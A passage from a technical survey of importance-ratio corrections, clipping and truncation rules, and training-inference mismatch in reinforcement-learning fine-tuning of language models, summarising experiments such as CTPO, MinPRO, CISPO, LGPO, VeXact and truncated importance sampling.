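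The model's architecture may explain much of this. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each layer sends a token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Zheng and colleagues found that after a single update, about 10% of the experts active for the same response had changed. A token's probability can jump when its experts change, while the average over a long response moves much less. GRPO trained properly only with Routing Replay, which stores the experts active under the old policy and reuses them during the update. GSPO worked without it. The case for GSPO is therefore stronger for mixture-of-experts models than for dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

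### Testing the prefix ratio in training

Zhang and colleagues compared CTPO with GRPO and GSPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems, rewarding the outcome of each response. The models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, could write and run Python code over up to five turns, with a limit of 8,000 tokens. The scores are averages over four competition benchmarks, with 32 attempts per problem:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
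|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.2 | 54.6 |
| GSPO | 47.7 | 55.5 |
| CTPO | 51.4 | 58.8 |

CTPO had the best average for both models. With the larger model, however, it scored lower than GRPO on the HMMT benchmark (48.0 against 51.5) and 0.3 points lower than GSPO on the BRUMO benchmark.

The gain for the larger model also depended heavily on how CTPO clips. Because the log of the prefix product varies more at later positions, CTPO widens its limits in proportion to √t. At token 50 the limits are about 0.84 and 1.42, so CTPO would drop that token's term in the 100-token example if the advantage were positive. When Zhang and colleagues used the prefix product with fixed limits, the average fell to 55.7, almost the same as GSPO's 55.5. About three-quarters of the difference between fixed and widening limits came from one benchmark, AIME 2025.

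Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, also derive the prefix product as the exact correction, but they consider it too unstable to use. Their method, MinPRO, replaces the ratios before token t with the smallest of them:

$$w_t=r_t\cdot\min_{i<t}r_i.$$

In the 100-token example, this gives 1.04 at token 50 and 0.96 at token 100. MinPRO is meant to give a token less influence when the current policy would have been unlikely to write something before it. The minimum is a crude substitute for the product. It never rises as the response gets longer, and some early token has almost always become less likely, so it can reflect a drop in the prefix's probability but rarely a rise.

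Lei and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers. They made 16 updates per batch and delayed some batches to increase the lag. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks. Two of the baselines, CISPO and M2PO, use the same single-token ratio as GRPO but limit extreme values differently.

| Method | Lag of 0–15 updates | Lag of 32–47 | Lag of 64–79 |
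|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.8 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| GSPO | 59.2 | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| CISPO | 58.7 | 56.8 | 56.6 |
| M2PO | 58.5 | 58.7 | 56.9 |
| MinPRO | 59.3 | 59.4 | 58.3 |

At the shortest lag, only 1.5 points separate the five methods, as the first-order argument would suggest. At a lag of 32–47 updates, the three methods with the single-token ratio score from 46.4 to 58.7, so how a method handles extreme ratios matters much more here than which ratio it uses. MinPRO leads M2PO by only 0.7 points, and by 0.5 with the 14-billion-parameter model. All these scores are from each run's best checkpoint on the evaluation benchmarks, so a later collapse doesn't lower them.

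Lei and colleagues also tested the exact prefix product, the theoretically correct weight, at a lag of 64–79 updates, keeping MinPRO's other settings. It scored 52.7, which is 3.9 points below the 56.6 scored by CISPO, which has the same objective and limits but uses the single-token ratio. The prefix geometric mean, which is PNPO's ratio, scored 57.3. Lei and colleagues attribute the product's poor result to its extreme values, which repeatedly hit the limits.

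Response length may explain much of that failure, since responses in this experiment could reach 20,480 tokens and the product's variance grows exponentially with length. The exact correction might therefore work in an RLHF run with short responses, but all these experiments used verifiable rewards rather than a reward model.

### Correcting for part of the prefix

A run can also apply just a fraction of the prefix correction. Siboni studies a family of weights that runs from PPO's ratio to the prefix product:

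$$w_t=r_t\Big(\prod_{i<t}r_i\Big)^{\alpha}.$$

An α of 0 gives PPO and an α of 1 gives the full correction. At token 50 of the example, an α of 0.1 gives a weight of 1.12, between PPO's 1.02 and the full correction's 2.69.

Siboni first tested these weights on a toy problem small enough to calculate everything exactly, with a four-symbol vocabulary, six-token responses and a reward that depended only on the last token. At the largest policy shift, PPO's expected gradient was poorly aligned with the true gradient, with a cosine similarity of 0.20 (1 would be perfect alignment). An α of 0.25 raised the similarity to 0.53 and reduced the mean squared error of the estimated improvement from 0.296 to 0.203. The full correction had no bias, but its variance raised the error to 2.90.

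Most of Siboni's training experiments involve scheduling factory jobs, not language. The policy builds a schedule in 12 to 50 decisions and, in the main comparisons, earns a reward of 1 for meeting a deadline. With published training settings, the policy moved so little between updates that the correction beat PPO in only 4 of 60 paired comparisons. The correction helped more on a hard seven-machine problem, where Siboni raised reuse to 30 inner epochs per batch for the first 50 iterations. Corrected runs learned faster than uncorrected runs with the same reuse, and their advantage grew as the deadline tightened. But on an easier problem with the standard amount of reuse, leaving the correction on for the whole run gave worse results than PPO.

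Siboni found a similar pattern in a small language-model experiment, which trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to fill in a six-slot record and used a rule to check the result. When the correct last entry depended on the first, an α of 0.1 raised the average reward early in training by 6.7 percentage points over PPO, with gains on all 16 random seeds, while the full correction gained 0.1 points. When the correct last entry did not depend on the first, the full correction lost 4.4 points and did worse than PPO on all ten seeds. Siboni expects the best α to shrink towards zero as sequences get longer, which would make the full correction a poor default for long responses.

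In *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem with a window of several consecutive tokens. Multiplying the ratios within the window increased the variance and triggered too much clipping, so they switched to a weighted geometric mean. They trained on programming problems and tested on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems. Accuracy rose from PPO's 80.5% to 84.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model, or about six more problems solved, and from 39.0% to 40.3% for a 1-billion-parameter model, or about two more. Their method also adds prediction modules that PPO lacks, so the gain may not come from the ratio alone.

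PNPO uses the whole prefix but replaces the product of its token ratios with their geometric mean. With one inner epoch on mathematical reasoning, it did not consistently beat GSPO. Its advantage appeared only when training used each batch for four epochs.

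## Limiting extreme weights by clipping, truncation or masking

Whichever ratio a run uses, some tokens' ratios end up far from 1, and a few of these tokens can dominate a gradient step. Clipping removes the gradient from tokens whose ratios have already moved far enough, truncation caps the weight of tokens with extreme ratios, and masking leaves such tokens out altogether. In Lei and colleagues' experiments with old responses, the choice among these methods mattered more than the choice of ratio.

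### PPO's clipped objective

For each token, PPO maximises

$$L_t=\min\big(r_tA_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

where r_t is the token's importance ratio and A_t its advantage. The clip function raises any ratio below 1 − ε to 1 − ε and lowers any ratio above 1 + ε to 1 + ε. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

If the minimum is the first term, the token's gradient is r_t A_t ∇log π, the ordinary policy gradient weighted by the ratio. If the minimum is the second term and the ratio lies outside the limits, the objective is constant, so the gradient is zero. The table shows the four cases outside the limits.

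| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Weight on the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

The weight is zero when the policy has moved the token's probability more than 20% in the direction the advantage favours. When the policy has moved it in the wrong direction, the gradient remains and pushes it back. A probability can move in the wrong direction because all tokens share the same network, so an update that makes one token more likely also changes the probabilities of others. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, describes the objective as a pessimistic bound because taking the minimum prevents it from exceeding the unclipped objective.

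Even with clipping, a ratio can move outside the range 0.8 to 1.2. Every ratio is 1 on the first update of a batch, so nothing is clipped, and one large step can move a ratio to 1.5. The token's own gradient is then zero, so it doesn't move the ratio back, and updates on other tokens can move it further away.

### What clipping wastes and what it leaves unbounded

In the earlier two-response example, the behaviour policy gave each response a probability of 0.5, and the current policy gives the better one 0.8. The better response has a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.6, and the worse one has a negative advantage and a ratio of 0.4. Exact importance weights recover the true gradient, which is 1. If each response is a single token, PPO gives both a weight of zero, so its estimate is 0 however large the batch is. PPO would have stopped learning from this batch once the better response reached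 a probability of 0.6, where the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8. The responses took compute to generate and score, and they still contain useful information, but PPO needs a new batch to make further progress.

The upper limit affects rare tokens most. A token with a probability of 1% reaches the limit when it rises to 1.2%. A token that starts above 83% can never reach it, because its probability would have to exceed 100%. Lambert points out that the rare tokens may include key reasoning steps, and clipping can keep the model from learning to produce them more reliably. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the company MiniMax, says that low-probability tokens tended to have high ratios during training, and that clipping removed them after the first update on each batch.

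Clipping also leaves some large weights in place. If a token's probability was 0.1% under the old policy and is now 2%, its ratio is 20. When the token's advantage is negative, PPO gives its gradient a weight of 20, and the objective places no upper limit on this weight. Some software adds a second limit for this case. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) describes how verl's version of PPO drops a token with a negative advantage once its ratio passes 3.

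*When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) argues that, among the positive-advantage tokens that clipping leaves alone, the ratio gives too little weight to those that have become less likely and too much to those that training has already reinforced. Each update increases the weight of the reinforced tokens, which reinforces them further, until PPO's clipping stops the loop at a weight of 1.2. The concern is about how fast the policy learns, and it applies mainly to the tokens that have become less likely, whose weights can approach zero. These low weights aren't an error in the importance sampling, which is supposed to count a token less when the current policy rarely generates it.

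### Alternative limits

The table below compares PPO with five alternatives by the weight each puts on a token's gradient. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for a positive advantage and the second for a negative one. The limits for the first five named methods come from Marek and Ryabinin, but the table omits the extra limit at 3. GIPO's width setting σ is 1.

| Rule | Ratio 0.3 | Ratio 1.25 | Ratio 3 | Ratio 10 |
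|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.3 | 1.25 | 3 | 10 |
| PPO (0.8 to 1.2) | 0.3 / 0 | 0 / 1.25 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 10 |
| DAPO (0.8 to 1.28) | 0.3 / 0 | 1.25 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 10 |
| CISPO (cap of 2) | 0.3 | 1.25 | 2 | 2 |
| IcePop (keeps 0.5 to 5) | 0 | 1.25 | 3 | 0 |
| TOPR (cap of 1 if negative) | 1 / 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GIPO (σ = 1) | 0.15 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 0.71 |

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises only the upper clipping limit. This gives rare tokens with positive advantages slightly more room to increase in probability, but a token that starts at 1% loses its gradient at 1.28% rather than 1.2%, which is a small difference. Weights on tokens with negative advantages still have no upper bound.

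**CISPO** (clipped importance sampling policy optimisation), which *MiniMax-M1* introduced, caps the weight and keeps the gradient. It computes the capped ratio, treats it as a constant and multiplies it by A_t log π, which still has a gradient. Capping the ratio inside PPO's objective would instead make the whole term constant and remove its gradient. The cap introduces some bias. With a cap of 2, for example, a token that should have a weight of 10 gets a weight of 2. MiniMax also used CISPO for a later series of models. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports a lower limit of zero, which lets the weight approach zero for tokens that the current policy is now very unlikely to produce.

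The drawback of CISPO is that it keeps updating on a token however far the token's ratio has moved. With a cap of 2, a token with a positive advantage and a ratio of 3 still gets a gradient of weight 2 on every further update from that batch. The cap limits how much noise one token can add without limiting how far the policy moves.

IcePop masks any token whose ratio falls outside a set range, whatever the sign of its advantage. Removing a token with a ratio of 0.3 loses little, because its correct weight is small. A token with a ratio of 10 should count heavily, so masking it makes sense mainly if such a ratio is more likely to come from an error than from learning. IcePop uses the mask for differences between the generation and training software, and keeps PPO's clipping for differences between versions of the policy.

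Masking can also apply to whole responses. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) describes a version in which a response whose ratio falls outside an accepted interval contributes no gradient, but its tokens still count in the denominator of the average loss. If all responses are equally long and half are masked, the gradient is half as large as it would be if the loss were averaged over only the unmasked responses.

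**TOPR** (tapered off-policy REINFORCE) gives responses with positive advantages a weight of 1 and weights the rest by the whole-response ratio, capped at 1. It treats the two groups differently because a log-probability has no lower bound, so training can keep lowering that of an unwanted response indefinitely. Marek and Ryabinin saw a related effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on an arithmetic task with verifiable rewards, using fixed responses from a sampler they never updated. Training was stable only when no reward was negative.

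TOPR's weight on a bad response can fall quickly. If each token in a 1,000-token response has become 0.5% less likely, the ratio for the whole response is about 0.007. A good response with the same ratio would keep its full weight, so TOPR keeps training the policy to imitate successful responses that it would now rarely generate. This makes old responses useful for longer, but the result no longer estimates the current policy's gradient.

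**GIPO** (Gaussian importance sampling policy optimisation) replaces the hard limits with a smooth curve. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GIPO*, multiply each ratio by a factor that falls as the ratio moves away from 1 in either direction:

$$w_t=r_t\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\log r_t)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The weight never exceeds exp(σ²/2). When σ is 1, this maximum is about 1.65 and occurs at a ratio of about 2.7. A smaller σ keeps the policy closer to the old one but adds more bias. The gradient never becomes exactly zero, but when σ is 1, a token with a ratio of 0.1 has a weight of only 0.007 and contributes almost nothing.

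Lu and colleagues developed GIPO for replay, where they found that hard clipping left many stored samples contributing almost nothing. Across ten simulated robot tasks with stale data, GIPO had an average normalised score of 0.73, compared with 0.18 for PPO and 0.41 for SAPO, another smooth method. With σ at 0.2, GIPO's score fell to 0.54, still ahead of both. The gaps were smaller with fresher data. They also calculated the exact bias and variance of each method in a tiny grid world. With the stalest data, PPO's gradient had zero variance because clipping had removed every sample. None of these experiments trained a model to write text, so they are better evidence that hard clipping wastes stale samples than that GIPO should be used for RLHF.

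Little direct evidence shows which of these rules works best on language models. Marek and Ryabinin tested most of them with the same objective and optimiser, training Qwen3-0.6B on the arithmetic task and refreshing the model that generated responses only every 64 updates. PPO and DAPO remained stable, but the best results came from combining capping or masking with score centering, a correction introduced in the same work. Each method used published or default limits without further tuning, which may have favoured some of them.

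### Correcting the gradient and restraining the update

The importance ratio has two jobs in PPO. As a weight, it corrects for the fact that an older policy wrote the response. As the trigger for clipping, it restrains how far one batch can move the policy. Researchers call a limit of this second kind a *trust region*. The gradient for one token shows the two jobs separately:

$$\nabla L_t=\underbrace{c_t}_{\text{restraint}}\cdot A_t\cdot\underbrace{r_t}_{\text{correction}}\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

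where c_t is 0 if PPO clips the token and 1 otherwise. A run can remove the correction by setting r_t to 1 in this formula while still using the real ratio to decide c_t. It can remove the restraint by setting c_t to 1 everywhere.

In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of removing the importance-ratio correction and of removing clipping. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct using GRPO without a KL penalty on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target, and an automatic check supplies the reward. Each batch contained eight responses to each of 128 prompts and was used for two updates. Over 300 steps, removing the correction barely affected stability and made learning only marginally worse. Removing clipping made training unstable. DAPO and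 GSPO also remained stable without the correction.

The short lag and the clipping help explain the first result. On the first of the two updates every ratio is 1, so there is nothing to correct, and the second uses responses that are only one update old. Clipping further reduces the effect of removing the correction, because most of the tokens it leaves in have ratios between 0.8 and 1.2, and replacing those ratios with 1 changes each weight by at most 0.2. Removing the correction biases the gradient, but clipping already biases it, and the extra bias is small at such a short lag.

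Removing clipping has a larger effect because clipping restrains tokens whose probabilities are changing unusually fast. Without clipping, if a token's ratio has passed 1.2 after a single update, the second update pushes it further in the same direction.

### The exception for Dr. GRPO

Clipping was not essential in every version of this experiment. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, but does not divide by the group's standard deviation. Zhang, Kim and colleagues repeated the test with it and recorded the reward after 300 steps:

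| Version | Final reward |
|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 0.74 |
| Without the correction | 0.71 |
| Without clipping | 0.73 |

They attribute this to Dr. GRPO's smaller updates. Suppose one response in a group of eight is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The correct response has an advantage of 0.875 in Dr. GRPO. GRPO divides this by the standard deviation of the rewards, 0.33, which raises it to about 2.6. Larger advantages make each sample change the policy more, so GRPO would depend more on clipping.

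This can't be the whole explanation. The runs used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales gradients by their recent size, so making every advantage two or three times larger should change the steps very little. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much groups count relative to one another, but the effect is modest, since it multiplies advantages by three when one response in eight is correct and by two when half are. Zhang, Kim and colleagues also leave open whether Dr. GRPO would stay stable without clipping in a longer run.

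### Collapse with one update per batch

With one update per batch, a run trains only on responses from the current policy, so every ratio is 1 when the optimiser computes the gradient. No correction is needed, and clipping has no effect. In Zhang, Kim and colleagues' experiments, GRPO improved at first under these conditions and then collapsed during an 800-step run, with the policy far from its starting point. They saw a similar late decline when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems.

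An unbiased gradient therefore doesn't guarantee a stable run, because it gives the right direction for a small step, on average, but doesn't determine how large a step is safe. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 did not prevent the collapse on Countdown either, and the reward fell to zero around step 900. The experiments included no stronger penalty in this setting.

Generation and training software can give slightly different probabilities for the same model, so a run with one update per batch may still be slightly off-policy. These runs recomputed the old log-probabilities with the training software, which keeps the ratio at exactly 1 despite any such difference. Part of the instability could therefore come from a mismatch that the ratio did not measure.

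### Restraining updates without a ratio

Zhang, Kim and colleagues propose LGPO (likelihood-gated policy optimisation), which can limit updates even when the importance ratio is 1. It averages the log-probability of a response's tokens under the current policy and drops the response if the average is above −0.15, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.86. LGPO doesn't use the importance ratio, so it doesn't need the old policy's probabilities.

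The argument for the threshold starts from the smallest possible KL divergence when an outcome's probability changes from p by a small amount δ:

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

Raising a probability from 50% to 51% produces a KL divergence of about 0.0002 nats, while raising it from 95% to 96% produces about 0.001. The same change in probability therefore shifts the distribution more when the starting probability is already high.

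This argument's weakness is that it assumes a fixed change in probability. A language model computes probabilities from raw scores called logits, and a fixed change Δz in one token's logit changes its probability by roughly p(1 − p)Δz. Substituting this for δ gives a KL divergence of about p(1 − p)(Δz)²/2, which is smallest for very confident tokens. Zhang, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the raw gradients on such tokens are small, but reply that the Adam optimiser makes update size largely insensitive to gradient size.

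The LGPO experiments give better support than the formula does. Dropping the same share of responses at random led to collapse within 100 steps, so LGPO's stability doesn't come just from training on less data. Dropping only confident responses with positive advantages also failed. Dropping those with negative advantages seems to matter too, perhaps because a wrong answer still contains many correct steps, and a negative advantage makes all of them less likely.

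LGPO stayed stable with one update per batch, while GRPO collapsed. On mathematics problems with four updates per batch, LGPO averaged 26.0 across four benchmarks with the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 25.5 for GRPO. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the averages were 34.0 for LGPO and 33.0 for GRPO. These differences are too small to show that LGPO learns better. An epoch took 2.85 hours with LGPO and 3.37 with GRPO, because LGPO skips the pass that recomputes old probabilities. GRPO would save much of that time too if it reused the probabilities stored during generation.

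On Countdown, LGPO's gate removed 24.7% of all training tokens, while GSPO's clipping removed 1.6%. Almost half of the tokens LGPO removed had zero advantage, so the model would have learned nothing from them, but 45% had negative advantages and 6% had positive ones.

LGPO also did well when batches were reused more, although it has no importance correction. With 16 updates per batch on Countdown, it finished with a reward of 0.76, compared with 0.66 for GRPO and 0.70 for LGPO's gate combined with clipping. So the correction may also be unnecessary at longer lags than the two-update experiment tested, though Zhang, Kim and colleagues expect LGPO to get worse when responses are old enough. All of their experiments used verifiable rewards and models of at most 3 billion parameters.

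### RLHF runs that did not need clipping

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) came to a different conclusion about clipping in an earlier RLHF study, *Back to Basics*. They trained Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B with reward models built from human preferences, using one dataset for summarizing Reddit posts and another of conversations in which people had judged which reply was more helpful or harmless. PPO clipped the loss less than 5% of the time on average for every combination of model and dataset. When they turned clipping off for both the policy and the critic, the reward curve did not get worse and may have improved slightly. They then removed the ratio as well, which reduced PPO to an ordinary policy gradient with a learned baseline.

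Their explanation is that RLHF starts from a model that has already learned to write well. After the first token of a response, their fine-tuned Llama model put about 60% of its probability on the most likely next token and more than 90% on the top 16. They argue that having so few realistic choices makes gradients less noisy and makes large, destructive updates rare. PPO's safeguards were designed for agents that start from random weights.

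That explanation doesn't account for the difference from Countdown, where the model had also been through extensive training. Ahmadian and colleagues also consider concentrated probabilities a source of stability, whereas Zhang, Kim and colleagues found that the most confident responses caused collapse.

The amount of reuse doesn't explain the difference either. Both experiments made two updates per batch, and both used a learning rate of one in a million. Several other differences could matter:

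- **The KL penalty.** Ahmadian and colleagues used coefficients of 0.03 for summaries and normally 0.10 for conversations. The Countdown ablation had no penalty. This is probably the best-supported explanation, because Zhang, Kim and colleagues also tested an objective with neither a ratio nor clipping. It collapsed within about 120–180 steps, and a sufficiently strong KL penalty stabilised it. The coefficients are hard to compare directly, since the rewards have different scales.
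- **The advantages.** Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO runs used a critic and did not divide by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. Dr. GRPO also omits that division, and it survived 300 steps on Countdown without clipping.
- **The length of the run.** The published curves without clipping are for Llama-7B on conversations. That run used batches of 2,048 responses and made two passes over at most 112,000 prompts, or about 110 batches. Some of the failures on Countdown appeared only after several hundred.
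- **The length of the responses.** In Ahmadian and colleagues' conversation runs with Llama, the final PPO model wrote an average of 16.5 tokens per response. With so little text, errors have less room to accumulate than in a long chain of reasoning.

The low rate of clipping is only limited evidence that clipping is unimportant, because a small share of tokens can matter a great deal if they are the ones changing fastest. GSPO clipped only 1.6% of tokens on Countdown, and GRPO clipped far fewer tokens than GSPO in Zheng and colleagues' experiments. Yet GRPO became unstable on Countdown without clipping.

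The reward curve also wouldn't show any harm from exploiting the reward model's errors, a kind of over-optimisation that Ahmadian and colleagues did not study. Their result shows that PPO can raise the reward model's score without clipping in short runs with a substantial KL penalty. It doesn't justify removing clipping from runs with a weaker penalty or many more updates per batch. Clipping adds almost no computation once the ratio is known, so there is little to gain by removing it from an RLHF run.

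## When generation and training software disagree

Even a run that makes only one update per batch can be off-policy, because two programs run the model. A fast generation engine such as vLLM or SGLang writes the responses, and a training framework such as FSDP or Megatron computes the gradients. Given the same weights and text, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the next token.

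Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found tokens to which vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP a probability of 0, although both were running the same model. Such extreme cases are rare. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the average difference by generating answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with SGLang and recomputing the token probabilities with Megatron. The KL divergence per token was 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model, and 0.0015 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

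These differences compound over a response. If they are small and independent, the earlier formula for the variance of whole-response weights implies that, before the first update, a batch of 1,000-token responses has an effective fraction of about 28% for the dense model and 5% for the mixture-of-experts model. With 300-token responses, the fractions are 68% and 40%. The mismatch should affect RLHF too, although all the language-model training experiments below used verifiable rewards, mostly for mathematics.

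### Where the difference comes from

Computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. BF16, the 16-bit format that most training runs use, has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1 after rounding, and adding another 0.003 still gives 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives about 1.0078 after rounding.

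Generation and training software use different *kernels*, the low-level GPU programs that carry out each operation. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Tail*, point out that the two sides' attention kernels add terms in different orders, that generation engines may store intermediate results in 8 bits, and that the two sides round at different points. An engine may also switch kernels when the number of responses in progress changes, so it can give the same token different probabilities at different times.

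In mixture-of-experts models, rounding can also change which experts a token goes through. The router picks the highest-scoring experts at each layer, so when two are nearly tied for the last place, a tiny error can change which one is picked. Ma and colleagues found that about 10% of routing decisions differed between generation and training, and 94% of tokens used a different expert in at least one layer.

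The mismatch is usually largest for unlikely tokens. Li, Xu and colleagues show that if rounding changes each logit by at most ε, the log-probability of a token with probability p changes by at most about 2ε(1 − p). If ε is 0.05, the limit is 0.001 for a token with 99% probability and 0.099 for one with 1% probability. These errors don't average out over the tokens in a batch, because the generator is more likely to pick a rare token when an error has raised its probability.

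### Testing the mismatch on its own

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests whether such small differences can ruin a training run by themselves. It introduces VeXact, a generation engine that uses the same model code and kernels as the training software and computes every sum in a fixed order, so the two programs produce bit-for-bit identical probabilities.

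The cleanest comparison used REINFORCE with one update per batch, so there was no lag or clipping. With Qwen3-30B-A3B and vLLM, performance improved until about step 280, after which training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 29.3% to 6.7%. With VeXact instead of vLLM, training reward reached 0.753 and accuracy reached 53.4%. A dense 1.7-billion-parameter model was also much more stable with VeXact. Only the generation engine differed, so this is strong evidence that the mismatch can cause collapse on its own.

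### Three policies and two ratios

Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, describes a correction that keeps track of three policies:

1. The *generator's policy*, μ, writes the response. The engine stores the log-probability of each token it samples.
2. The *starting policy*, π_old, has the same weights, but the training software runs it. It supplies a second log-probability for each token before the first update.
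3. The *current policy*, π_θ, starts out equal to π_old and changes with every update.

The ratio between the current policy and the generator's policy is then a product of two ratios:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}{\mu}}_{w_t}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}}_{r_t}.$$

The first ratio, w_t, corrects for the data's origin and stays fixed while the run trains on the batch. The second, r_t, measures how far training has moved the token's probability since the batch began, so it's the one to clip. The objective for one token is

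$$L_t=w_t\,\min\big(r_tA_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_t\big).$$

Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman introduced this method, *decoupled PPO*, in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021), before the mismatch became a concern for language models. They noticed that the ratio's two functions can use different old policies. The correction must use the policy that generated the data, but the restraint can use any recent policy, which they call the *proximal policy*, even if it generated none of the data.

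Hilton and colleagues tested the idea on 16 video games by holding data in a buffer before using it. Treating a recent policy as the source of the data made training highly unstable, even when the data was slightly old. Using the true source for both purposes slowed learning with slightly old data because it restrained updates more than necessary. The decoupled version lost little performance until the data was about eight iterations old, or over 500,000 game steps. The mismatch in these tests came from old data rather than rounding, but w_t corrects for both if π_old is the policy at the start of the update phase.

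### Recomputing the old probabilities or reusing the generator's

Many runs use only two policies and so avoid the extra weight w_t. One option is to recompute the old probabilities with the training software and use them in PPO's ratio. The other, which verl calls *bypass mode*, is to use the generator's stored probabilities there instead.

Suppose the generator gave a token a probability of 0.10, the training software gave it 0.13 with the same weights, and an update has since raised that to 0.14. With a positive advantage and PPO's usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the methods treat the token as follows:

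| Method | Ratio that PPO clips | Weight on the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed probabilities, no correction | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Generator's probabilities | 1.40 | 0 |
| Decoupled PPO | 1.08 | 1.40 |

Recomputing the probabilities without a correction gives the token too little weight, because it ignores the difference between 0.10 and 0.13. Using the generator's probabilities gives the right ratio, but PPO clips the token even though training has changed its probability by only 8%. PPO would have clipped it even before the first update, when the ratio was 1.3. Decoupled PPO avoids both problems but needs the recomputed probabilities as well as the stored ones.

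Bypass mode avoids the extra forward pass that recomputing requires. It should not use a separate weight for the data's origin in addition to PPO's ratio, because that would apply the same correction twice.

Neither two-policy method kept training stable in the VeXact experiments, which trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems using GRPO with four updates per batch. With VeXact, the training reward stayed at about 0.93. With vLLM and recomputed probabilities, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. With the generator's probabilities, it fell to about 0.4 but stayed above zero.

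The recomputed run was also harder to diagnose. Its KL divergence between the current and starting policies stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling. Both policies ran on the training software, so the metric couldn't show how that software differed from the generator. Detecting the mismatch requires comparing π_old with μ.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* attributes the failure of bypass mode to updates that improve the probabilities in the training software but not in the generator. In the first ten steps of another run, 17.3% of token log-probabilities moved against the direction their advantages favoured. With VeXact, none did, which is surprising because updates for other tokens can move a token's log-probability the wrong way even without any mismatch.

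### Truncated importance sampling

When w_t is very large, it can make the gradient unstable. *Truncated importance sampling* (TIS), which Yao and colleagues proposed for this mismatch, replaces it with

$$\bar w_t=\min\!\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}{\mu},\,C\right),$$

where C is often 2. In the example above, the weight would remain 1.3. If the generator had given the token a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.10, the weight would fall from 13 to 2. The cap doesn't affect weights below 1, so TIS still gives less influence to tokens that the generator made too likely.

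Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, report that TIS improved training for Qwen2.5-32B on difficult mathematics problems, where the largest gap between the two probabilities was 1.0. It made no clear difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter model with smaller gaps. When they used PPO to train a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, TIS worked consistently, but recomputed probabilities alone, the generator's probabilities, and an uncapped w_t did not.

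TIS can also make faster, less precise generation practical. Generation took about 70% of the time in the 32-billion-parameter run. Using 8-bit precision speeds up generation but increases the mismatch, which hurt performance when left uncorrected. With TIS, 8-bit generation performed as well as BF16 generation with TIS and better than BF16 generation without it.

Other experiments show that TIS can delay a collapse without preventing it. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it initially solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound method should eventually solve nearly all of them. With BF16 and verl, GRPO reached 73% accuracy before declining. TIS raised the peak to 82%, but the run still collapsed. Weighting by the whole-response ratio and masking responses whose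 ratio exceeded a limit kept training stable, but learning was slow and accuracy reached at most 95%.

One reason is that TIS corrects each token separately, while the mismatch accumulates over the response. In the VeXact study, the correction that came closest to the results without mismatch combined TIS with a rule that rejected responses whose total mismatch was too large. The rule worked better when it used the difference between π_old and μ than the difference between π_θ and μ, which also includes changes from policy updates.

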